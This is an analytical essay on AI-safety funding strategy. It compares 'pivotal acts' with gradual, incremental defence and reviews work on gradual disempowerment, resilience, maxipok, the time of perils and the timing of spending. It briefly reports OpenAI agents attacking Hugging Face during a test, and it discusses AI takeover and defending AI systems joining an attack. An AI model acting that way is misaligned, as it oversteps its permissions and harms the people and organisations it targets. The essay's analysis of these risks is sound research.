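In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised one kind of pivotal act, in which the first team to build a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. The team might hack or threaten its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or turn the public against them with automated media campaigns. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously defended such plans.

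Advocates of a single decisive act argue from two premises that Critch broadly accepts: AGI could cause human extinction, and if a careful team builds a safe AGI while other projects continue, somebody will probably build an unsafe one later. They conclude that the careful team has to stop the others. Critch thinks this wrongly assumes that one team must do everything. He argues that a company will probably develop other startling abilities well before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential people who had not believed in the danger. Those people can then help regulate the technology.

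Critch also expects the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out. An organisation that intends to attack its competitors must hire people who are willing to act against the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its staff may start to suspect each other of disloyalty as it grows. Competitors who hear about the plan, perhaps from former employees, have reason to fear for their property and physical safety. They will race to build AGI first and take more risks on the way. If the team does succeed, it will feel pressure to use its power before someone takes it away.

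Critch accepts that humanity should have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AGI developers should build it. His alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of a large change. His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one organisation imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if companies designed the devices and governments installed them on their own territory. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult, and he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

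Yudkowsky replied that this plan sounds less frightening only because it is vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. His own example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run AI, and he said he chose those words to be frank about how alarming such acts are.

Another defender of pivotal acts distinguished two meanings of "safer". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator banned some tests for the virus. The ban was safer in that fewer bad tests did harm, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, an AGI project that waits for many institutions to agree may do no damage itself, but a careless rival may overtake it. This defender expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless somebody intervened, so any delay to the most careful project looked dangerous. Soares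 agreed with the complaint that a small group should not decide everyone's future. He thought such a group should end the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral progress.

The two approaches lead to different grants. A pivotal act by one team needs money for that team's research, while a pivotal process needs public demonstrations, regulators who understand the technology, and negotiations between governments. Parts of that process would be useful on their own. For example, a more secure internet would help even if nobody builds the pulse network. The network itself looks more like a one-shot intervention, because a rogue AI could move to countries that had not installed it.

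### Heroes and layers of defence

A critic on LessWrong objected to the term "pivotal act", arguing that it divides actions into two artificial classes and encourages people to come up with heroic ones, though complex systems are mostly not made safe by heroism. Nuclear plants owe most of their safety to layers of defence that stop a failure in one part from spreading to the next, even though a commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. A funder who looks only for pivotal acts might never consider a programme with an 80 per cent chance of persuading another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

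A defender found this historical argument weak. AGI would be new, so the rarity of heroes in the past shows little about whether AGI will require one. People can't use a general rule such as "complex systems become safe gradually" to recognize an exception to it. The defender also valued the term because it forces people to be concrete. People can see the drawbacks of a specific plan, whereas a hope that things will steadily improve can feel reassuring because nobody has worked out the details.

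The disagreement depends partly on how bad people expect the default outcome to be. Someone who thinks humanity is very likely to die unless something changes drastically will see little point in slightly improving developers' habits. The critic suspected that such people favour pivotal acts as a desperate gamble. The defender rejected this and compared a pivotal act to the key for a particular lock, arguing that looking for the key you need isn't gambling and that collecting other objects won't open the door.

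One weakness of the nuclear analogy is that engineers learned which safety layers a reactor needs partly by studying earlier accidents. Funders can apply the same method to AI only if they can also learn from its failures.

A third participant argued that many plans sound somewhat helpful, but that the world might still be in danger even if people carried out all of them. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe outcome a plan is supposed to reach. A funder can ask this about a whole portfolio of small grants without requiring any one of them to be decisive.

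### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Toby Ord has written that an existential catastrophe is by its nature "the decisive moment of human history". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this as an example of what she calls the decisive hypothesis, which holds that the danger from superintelligent AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken the systems society depends on, until some trigger causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

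Her illustration is set in 2040. Faked evidence has ruined public debate, hackers can get into important networks through household gadgets, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world could survive any one of these. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and people who no longer believe anything they read can't cooperate to restore order. Governments are too busy with trouble at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

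This argument is uncomfortably close to the one made by Arbital's imaginary grant applicant. In both, job losses and other ordinary harms lead through several steps to international conflict and endanger humanity. Kasirzadeh would presumably answer that the harms reinforce one another, so a funder who evaluates each chain separately will miss most of the danger. That may be true, but a scenario can't establish it. She calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect when a society nears a dangerous threshold. Funding this work early seems sensible because it would help test her hypothesis.

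She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

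Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers that build up across many banks. She wants governments to do both, and safety researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms combine as to how a superintelligence might fail.

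*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no single triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, so workers have money to spend and firms have reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and listen to them. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

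If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, firms and governments will no longer depend on people. Firms that insist on human managers lose business to firms that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content. Using one system to repair another may only move the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. All this could happen even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks. In the worst case, people can no longer afford necessities in a rapidly growing economy and have lost the power to change it.

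The change that Kulveit and colleagues fear is vast and permanent without being abrupt. If they are right, a method that made every AI faithfully pursue its owner's goals would not be enough to save humanity, although many people would call that a complete solution to alignment. They recommend four kinds of work:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.
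- **Limits on AI's influence.** Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, tax income from AI, and restrict what AI systems may own.
- **Stronger human influence.** This includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that represent people's interests.
- **"Ecosystem alignment".** This is basic research on how a civilisation of interacting people and AI systems could go on serving human values.

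Some of this work is plainly incremental. One good statistic on AI's share of the economy would be useful even if nobody produced another. Limits on AI are less incremental. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries accept them, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence, so they expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Ecosystem alignment is barely a field yet, and they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A funder who stops expecting a single decisive event still can't avoid hard, uncertain research.

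Most of the work would not necessarily go to people who study AI models, either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs. Much of the remedy it describes lies in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

Both accounts may underestimate how hard people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and suggest that AI could help states suppress protest. Jedlička's historical examples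 make a smooth decline less plausible, though they don't show that resistance would succeed.

Jedlička adds that people's expectations of AI could cause a crisis before the technology does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that superintelligence is near could provoke serious conflict, even if the belief is mistaken.

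### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and catastrophic expectations of AI. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy but barely improved productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, even if the underlying methods improve suddenly.

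They also regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, since an AI must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get the chance to do anything worse. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this reasoning, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test, before any customer had trusted them with anything.

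Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience doesn't rest entirely on this forecast, however. They also argue that nobody can put meaningful probabilities on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Arbital's page starts from much the same lack of numbers but advises people to look for acts that would change the whole situation.

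Such policies mostly concern the world around the AI. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these defences to help against misaligned AI as well as human criminals.

"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience policies by how much each depends on the paper's forecast. Protecting a free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems and requiring companies to report accidents should help whatever AI becomes. Releasing powerful models openly and encouraging competition between regulators should help if AI is a normal technology, but the paper concedes that both could make a superintelligence harder to control, and says governments should be ready to change course.

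For similar reasons, they oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Enforcement would grow harsher as AI became cheaper to build, and society would rely on only a few models. One flaw could then expose every product built on the same model, as when computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

By November 2026 the two were putting more weight on rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They classify views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. They think many AI executives see the potential but ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who treat slowing AI development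 as the main way to keep society safe. Others, they say, see the obstacles and want to preserve institutions as they are.

People in the missing quadrant would take both seriously. If AI discovers drugs faster than doctors can test them, for instance, they would try to make clinical trials quicker and better. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They wrote this while announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will study resilience among other things, so they have an interest in saying so. Their claim is about where money and effort go, so grant records can help to check it.

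Work of this kind is easy to find. In *Load-Bearing*, for example, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) set out a resilience agenda for AI in American critical infrastructure, where they think organisations are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. A funder who doesn't believe in superintelligence could still support this agenda to keep the power supply working.

### Whether resilience works against a stronger adversary

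Like many people, the blogger oliviahelens would like to believe that AI is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), she says she thinks this wish explains much of the popularity of the essay she is replying to. She stresses that governance and technical progress on alignment are urgent. If AI does become much more capable than people, the defences that protect society from accidents and criminals may not be enough.

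Suppose a power company has four layers of security and each stops nine attacks out of ten. If the layers fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But a much more capable attacker might get past every layer for the same reason, perhaps because it understands the software better than the people who wrote it. Recovery plans have a similar weakness. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week will survive most breakdowns, but an intelligent enemy can keep its computers down for longer than that, or attack its suppliers at the same time.

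Defenders would have capable AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. This helps less if the defending systems might join the attack, a danger Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage.

Even so, resilience could raise how capable an AI must be to take over. An AI that could defeat today's defences might fail against better ones, and people could then learn from the attempt. As with learning from failures, the benefit depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI takes only a month to go from being able to defeat today's defences to being able to defeat the improved ones, funding resilience will have done very little to prevent takeover, though it may still have prevented some ordinary accidents.

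Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that should help in any future "no regret" policies. That description is reasonable for a government deciding whether to require accident reports, but less accurate for a foundation with a fixed budget. A grant for early warning systems may do no harm in any future, but the foundation could still regret it if the same money would have paid for the alignment research that turned out to matter.

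## What models of spending imply about stakes, deadlines and thresholds

A foundation with a fixed budget needs a way to compare possible grants. It has to guess how likely an abrupt takeoff is and how well a programme will work. Arithmetic can help it find out which of these guesses affect its choice, though not whether they are right, and some beliefs that sound decisive have very little effect.

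### A worked example

Suppose a foundation must give its whole budget to one of two programmes. The one-shot programme funds the search for a complete solution to alignment, and the incremental programme funds testing, monitoring and security. The figures here, all hypothetical, show how many percentage points each programme would add to humanity's chance of survival.

| | Abrupt takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
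|---|---|---|
| One-shot programme | 4 | 1 |
| Incremental programme | 0.5 | 3 |

Let q be the probability of an abrupt takeoff. On average, the one-shot programme adds 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q points, and the incremental programme adds 0.5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2.5q points. The two are equal when 5.5q = 2, or q is about 0.36. The foundation should choose the one-shot programme only if q is higher than that. So a foundation that thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely than an abrupt one, by 60 per cent to 40, would still do better to fund the one-shot programme.

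Only the abruptness of the change has entered the calculation so far. Its size and its nearness enter in different places.

### Why larger stakes can leave the choice unchanged

Suppose the foundation decides that humanity's survival is worth a thousand times as much as it had thought. Both programmes are now worth a thousand times as much, so their ranking stays the same. The foundation may want to move money to AI safety from other causes, but it has no new reason to change how it divides the money within AI safety.

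This changes if the incremental programme also prevents lesser harms, such as fraud and hospital breakdowns. If the foundation counts only people alive today, and values these extra benefits as much as half a percentage point of survival, the incremental programme is worth 3.5 − 2.5q and the break-even rises to about 0.45. If the foundation later also counts future people, and survival becomes a thousand times more valuable, preventing the lesser harms is worth only 0.0005 of a percentage point and the break-even falls back to 0.36. A foundation that put q at 0.4 would then switch to the one-shot programme even though its forecast had not changed.

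The best-known case for enormous stakes is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars and supposes that each could support ten billion people, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes very little of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He reckoned that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is one per cent of a billion.

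Bostrom later turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the worked example, a funder who follows maxipok compares the percentage points and ignores the lesser harms. A point of survival gained by fixing security flaws counts as much as one from a theory of alignment, so the rule doesn't favour one-shot work as such.

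The size of the stakes also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad for the people it kills, but preventing future people from existing is not itself bad. Extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. That would be a huge disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty or disease, so a donor with this view might reasonably fund something else. The donor would also have a reason to want faster progress, since people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

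In a working paper, Bostrom (2026) extends this reasoning by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that, on a person-affecting view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A funder who accepted this would have little reason to pay for an indefinite halt, but good tests to run during the pause would be valuable.

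### Whether the future is nearly all or nothing

Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally acceptable. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against that assumption in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5 per cent worse. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, maxipok recommends forming the government even though the expected value is 95 with it and 99 without it.

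MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it. The subscript b marks what happens if the money is wasted, and x what happens if the funder acts:

gain = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the gain from making the surviving futures better. For the world government, these are +1 and −5. Maxipok is a safe guide only if the second gain is always small. MacAskill and Assadi say this would be true if futures fell into two tight clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good, and no action could move the future outside them. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary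 continuously in how good they are.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. People might also become so rich that they spend nearly everything on their moral goals, but still have the wrong goals, such as covering the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

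Another defence of maxipok is that a world of a hundred billion happy people already seems to most of us close to as good as a future could be, so perhaps nearly any future that avoids catastrophe is near the maximum. But a hellish world seems to get much worse as it gets bigger. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, even a tiny chance of a vast hell could make humanity's survival undesirable on average, which would undermine maxipok.

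A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make any future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but note that different groups might divide the resources. If one group controlled 30 per cent of space and used it ideally, the future would be worth about 30 per cent of the best possible future, far from both clusters.

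A separate argument for maxipok is that nothing short of catastrophe has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly and check the copies for changes. They think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They make a good case that lasting effects are possible. It is much harder to show that a funder can tell in advance which grants will have lasting effects, or whether those effects will be good.

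Suppose, in the worked example, that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of survival and the incremental programme also makes every surviving future 2 per cent better, perhaps by spreading power more widely. That improvement is worth about one extra percentage point of survival, and it raises the break-even from 0.36 to about 0.55. Unlike the benefit of preventing fraud, this benefit grows with the stakes, so counting future people doesn't make it negligible.

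In *Better Futures*, MacAskill presents work on improving the future as a complement to preventing extinction. The topics include space governance, rights for AI systems, collective decision-making and catastrophes short of extinction. Much of this work is incremental, but a treaty that divides up other solar systems before anyone can reach them could be a single decision that settles everything afterwards. So a funder can reject the view that the only possible outcomes are utopia and extinction and still spend heavily on decisive moments.

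In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter objected that critics confuse maxipok as a heuristic with maxipok as a strict rule, and thought the heuristic could be valuable even if the rule is false. This seems right for a funder choosing between an alignment project and a cybersecurity project, neither of which is likely to bring about a world government. The heuristic is less useful for judging a proposal to concentrate power for the sake of safety, where the main objection may be the harm to futures in which humanity survives.

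### The time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that being in more danger often doesn't make it more valuable for humanity to reduce the danger, because people who survive one danger may soon die of another.

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. In it, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

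Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later risks unchanged. If r is 20 per cent, the project adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2 per cent, the project adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When r is higher, the project prevents more risk but survival is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

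Later centuries may be better than this one, with more people living happier lives, but this raises the project's value less than one might hope. If the value of each century rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the project is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent. If value rises with the square of that number, the project is worth 4.5v. Neither figure is astronomical, and both would be far higher if the risk were low.

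Thorstad finds a better way to make the reduction enormously valuable, which is to assume that risk is high now, will fall soon and will then stay low (the time of perils hypothesis). The table gives the value, in centuries like ours, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
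| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad gives the example of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they spend, and might as well enjoy the time left.

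Risk also has to stay low afterwards. If the perils last two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1 per cent, but jumps back to 20 per cent every tenth century, the same method shows that these jumps reduce the value of the cut from 16 centuries to less than one.

A funder who expects AI to decide humanity's long-term future assumes something like a short time of perils, in which risk is high now and low afterwards. That assumption raises the value of both the one-shot and incremental programmes, as long as they only help people get through this century. The comparison changes if one project might end the perils for good. Suppose risk will otherwise stay at 20 per cent a century for ever, and a project has a 1 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.1 per cent in every later century. The project is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × (999 − 4), or about eight centuries, which is eighty times the value of cutting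 this century's risk to 18 per cent. But if risk will fall to 0.1 per cent after this century whatever anyone does, the project is worth nothing and the cut in this century's risk is worth 20 centuries. So the case for seeking pivotal acts depends on whether someone has to act to bring about lasting safety.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons to expect lasting safety. Humanity may grow wiser, but even if countries with a twentieth of the world's people learned to care about everyone, they would value safety at most twenty times as much. Rich societies may spend more on safety as extra consumption matters less to them, but new technology causes more of the risk than consumption does, and some safety technology is itself dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Settling other planets would mostly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the existential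 risk from these at about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six from all causes.

One strong reply in the forum thread *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* predicts that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries. The entry *Time of perils* attributes this reply to the researcher Carl Shulman. Better detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, for example, and AI could enforce treaties for billions of years. Shulman also points out that nobody needs to be sure of this for it to matter. In the table, a 50 per cent chance of the 16-century case is still worth eight centuries, so Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that safety will not come.

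Another commenter argued that survival is evidence of lower risk. If forecasters expect a basketball team to win 30 per cent of its games and it wins more than half, the team was probably better than they thought rather than lucky. Similarly, a civilisation that has lasted another 79 centuries probably wasn't facing a 20 per cent risk in each of them.

That reply lengthens the expected future without necessarily making the funder's work more valuable. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be fragile, with a 40 per cent risk every century, or robust, with none. The average risk this century is 20 per cent, and there is a good chance of a vast future. But cutting the risk by a tenth helps only if humanity is fragile, and then the future is short anyway. The expected gain is therefore 0.05v. A participant in the thread warned against combining the risks averted in one kind of world with the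 long future of another.

Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the argument that AI will end the time of perils, which is the paper's largest gap for a funder of AI safety. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses that argument. Asteroids and nuclear weapons threaten people again and again, but developing superintelligence may be a single trial. If it is impossible, or if people survive the transition, it won't kill them later. A benign superintelligence might then neutralise the other risks. This is a coherent reason to expect a short time of perils, but it relies on the event whose importance is in question. It is also in tension with Carlsmith's point that surviving one critical try may only lead to another.

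Thorstad accepts that, even if he is right, some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

### Deadlines and lead times

A nearer deadline doesn't automatically favour one-shot work either, because its effect depends on which work takes longer relative to the time left. If transformative AI arrives so soon that the incremental programme delivers only half its benefits, perhaps because power companies take years to install new monitoring, that programme's value falls to 1.5 − 1.25q and the break-even drops from 0.36 to about 0.12. If the deadline halves the benefits of both programmes, the break-even stays at 0.36. If only the one-shot programme loses half its benefits, because a theory of alignment needs another ten years, the break-even rises to about 0.63.

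Ord examined this kind of timing in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats dimly, so somebody who spends ten years on AI safety may discover that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. But some work is better done early:

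- **Course setting** means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, before it goes further.
- **Self-improvement**, such as training or better management, pays off for longer if it happens sooner.
- **Growth** brings in more people and money. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that people have to take in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

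Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, so there seemed to be decades to recruit people. A funder who expects transformative AI within three years would reach a different conclusion by the same reasoning. Direct work becomes more valuable to that funder, because a scheme that doubles the number of researchers in ten years would come too late to help and because the threat is close enough to see more clearly.

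Serial depth helps predict which direct work a deadline will hurt most. Developing a new mathematical theory of alignment or negotiating a treaty may involve many steps that have to be taken one after another, while an evaluator can test a model next week. But some incremental work, such as building a competent regulator, is also slow, so a funder needs to look at each project's lead time rather than its category. Ord was least sure about this factor, since the business examples he knew suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

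Ord later added a point from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt about hedging against an early deadline. If the number of people working on safety is growing, less work will have been done by an early date, so each extra contribution will matter more. Suppose the field will have done 100 person-years of work if AI comes early and 10,000 if it comes late, and that the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total. That person-year is worth 100 times as much if AI comes early. Even if the early date has only a 10 per cent chance, it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the expected benefit. So a funder might reasonably prepare for an early deadline they think is unlikely. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's portfolio than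 for one person's plans.

### Diminishing returns and thresholds

So far, the foundation in the worked example has had to choose a single programme. If each programme's benefits rise in proportion to spending, splitting the money between them has no advantage. At the break-even point, funding either programme or any mixture of the two adds 2.09 points.

The best projects usually get money first, so later grants achieve less. Suppose each programme's gain rises with the square root of spending, so that half the budget buys about 71 per cent of the full gain. At the break-even point, q = 0.36, an even split adds about 2.96 points (2 × 0.71 × 2.09), against 2.09 for either programme alone. The foundation should diversify even if it is fairly confident about takeoff. The best share for one-shot work is about 67 per cent at q = 0.5 and about 92 per cent at q = 0.8. A funder with diminishing returns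 should move money gradually as its beliefs change, whereas one with proportional returns should switch its whole budget as soon as q crosses 0.36.

A threshold can reverse this advice. If the one-shot programme achieves nothing unless it gets the whole budget, an even split wastes the half spent on it and adds only the 1.48 points from incremental work. The foundation would do better to give everything to either programme, so the threshold is a reason to concentrate money but not to favour one-shot work. The threshold also applies to the combined spending of all donors. If others have already raised nine-tenths of the cost of an indispensable experiment, the last tenth might be the best grant available.

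Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a much more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A single funder controls all the effective altruism money meant for AI risk, which they put at about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make humanity more prepared. As preparedness grows, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the best overall chance, allowing for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

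They concluded that the funder should usually spend between 5 and 35 per cent of its capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. A nearer deadline calls for faster spending, while the effect of the problem's difficulty depends on the deadline. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best average rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 25 per cent a year if making AGI safe is easy and 35 per cent if it is hard. With a median of 2050, it was about 15 per cent if safety is easy and about 5 per cent if it is hard. Presumably a funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

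Despite the S-shape, there is barely a threshold in spending. Cook and Corlouer report a score for success, roughly a probability discounted for other risks. The score is 0.09 with a tenth of the assumed budget, 0.32 with the full budget and 0.67 with ten times the budget. Each extra dollar adds less to the score than the one before across all the budgets they list, from a thousandth of the assumed amount upwards, probably because preparedness quickly becomes expensive. They assume that doubling a year's spending on research yields only 23 per cent more new research, compared with 41 per cent under the square-root rule.

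Their plans also divide the money about equally between research and influence at every level of difficulty and for every arrival date. So in this model, a nearer deadline changes how fast the funder spends much more than what it spends on. This is only indirect evidence about one-shot work, because research and influence each include both one-shot work and other work. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it can't be used to value a halt, which is one of the main one-shot interventions. And it counts AGI as either a success or a failure, an all-or-nothing assumption that MacAskill and Assadi reject.

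In the model, if the funder learns six months in advance that AGI is coming and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, the score rises by 36 per cent. If it has a year's warning and can spend a fifth of its money, the score rises by 56 per cent. A gradual takeoff is more likely to provide such a warning, so a funder that expects a gradual takeoff has some reason to keep projects ready to expand at short notice.

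The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some estimates. It also assumes the funder's capital grows steadily, at first by 20 per cent a year. More than half the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published.

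The estimated loss from planning around the wrong deadline may be a more reliable result, because it depends on comparing plans rather than on any one spending rate. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considered a funder who is nearly certain of the wrong date. Correcting the mistake raised the score by 40 per cent if the funder had expected AGI too late, but by only 20 per cent if it had expected AGI too early. A funder who can't decide between the two dates therefore has some reason to spend as if the earlier one were right.

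## What laboratories and research institutes say their work is for

Several AI laboratories and research institutes have published strategy documents that explain how they expect AI to develop and what work follows from that. These documents may not match what the organisations privately believe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay for safety research out of their own budgets, so they are funders as well as developers.

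### OpenAI's change of mind

*How we think about safety and alignment*, published by OpenAI in 2025, links a change in the company's forecast to a change in its safety work. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving only toy problems to being able to change the world. People who expect such a moment can only practice for it, by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a language model whose full version it initially withheld in 2019 because it feared malicious use.

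OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The company therefore practises iterative deployment, releasing models as it develops them, watching how they fail and how people misuse them, and improving its safeguards accordingly.

OpenAI no longer expects an abrupt change, but it still expects a vast one to begin within a few years. It thinks the world afterwards will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Yet it thinks no single intervention is likely to make AI safe. It proposes layers of training, monitoring and information security, so that an accident could happen only if every layer failed. Nearly all of this is incremental robustness work. The exception is OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI will help to align superintelligence.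 OpenAI admits that this is unproven, and putting an untrustworthy AI in charge of alignment research might be worse than using none.

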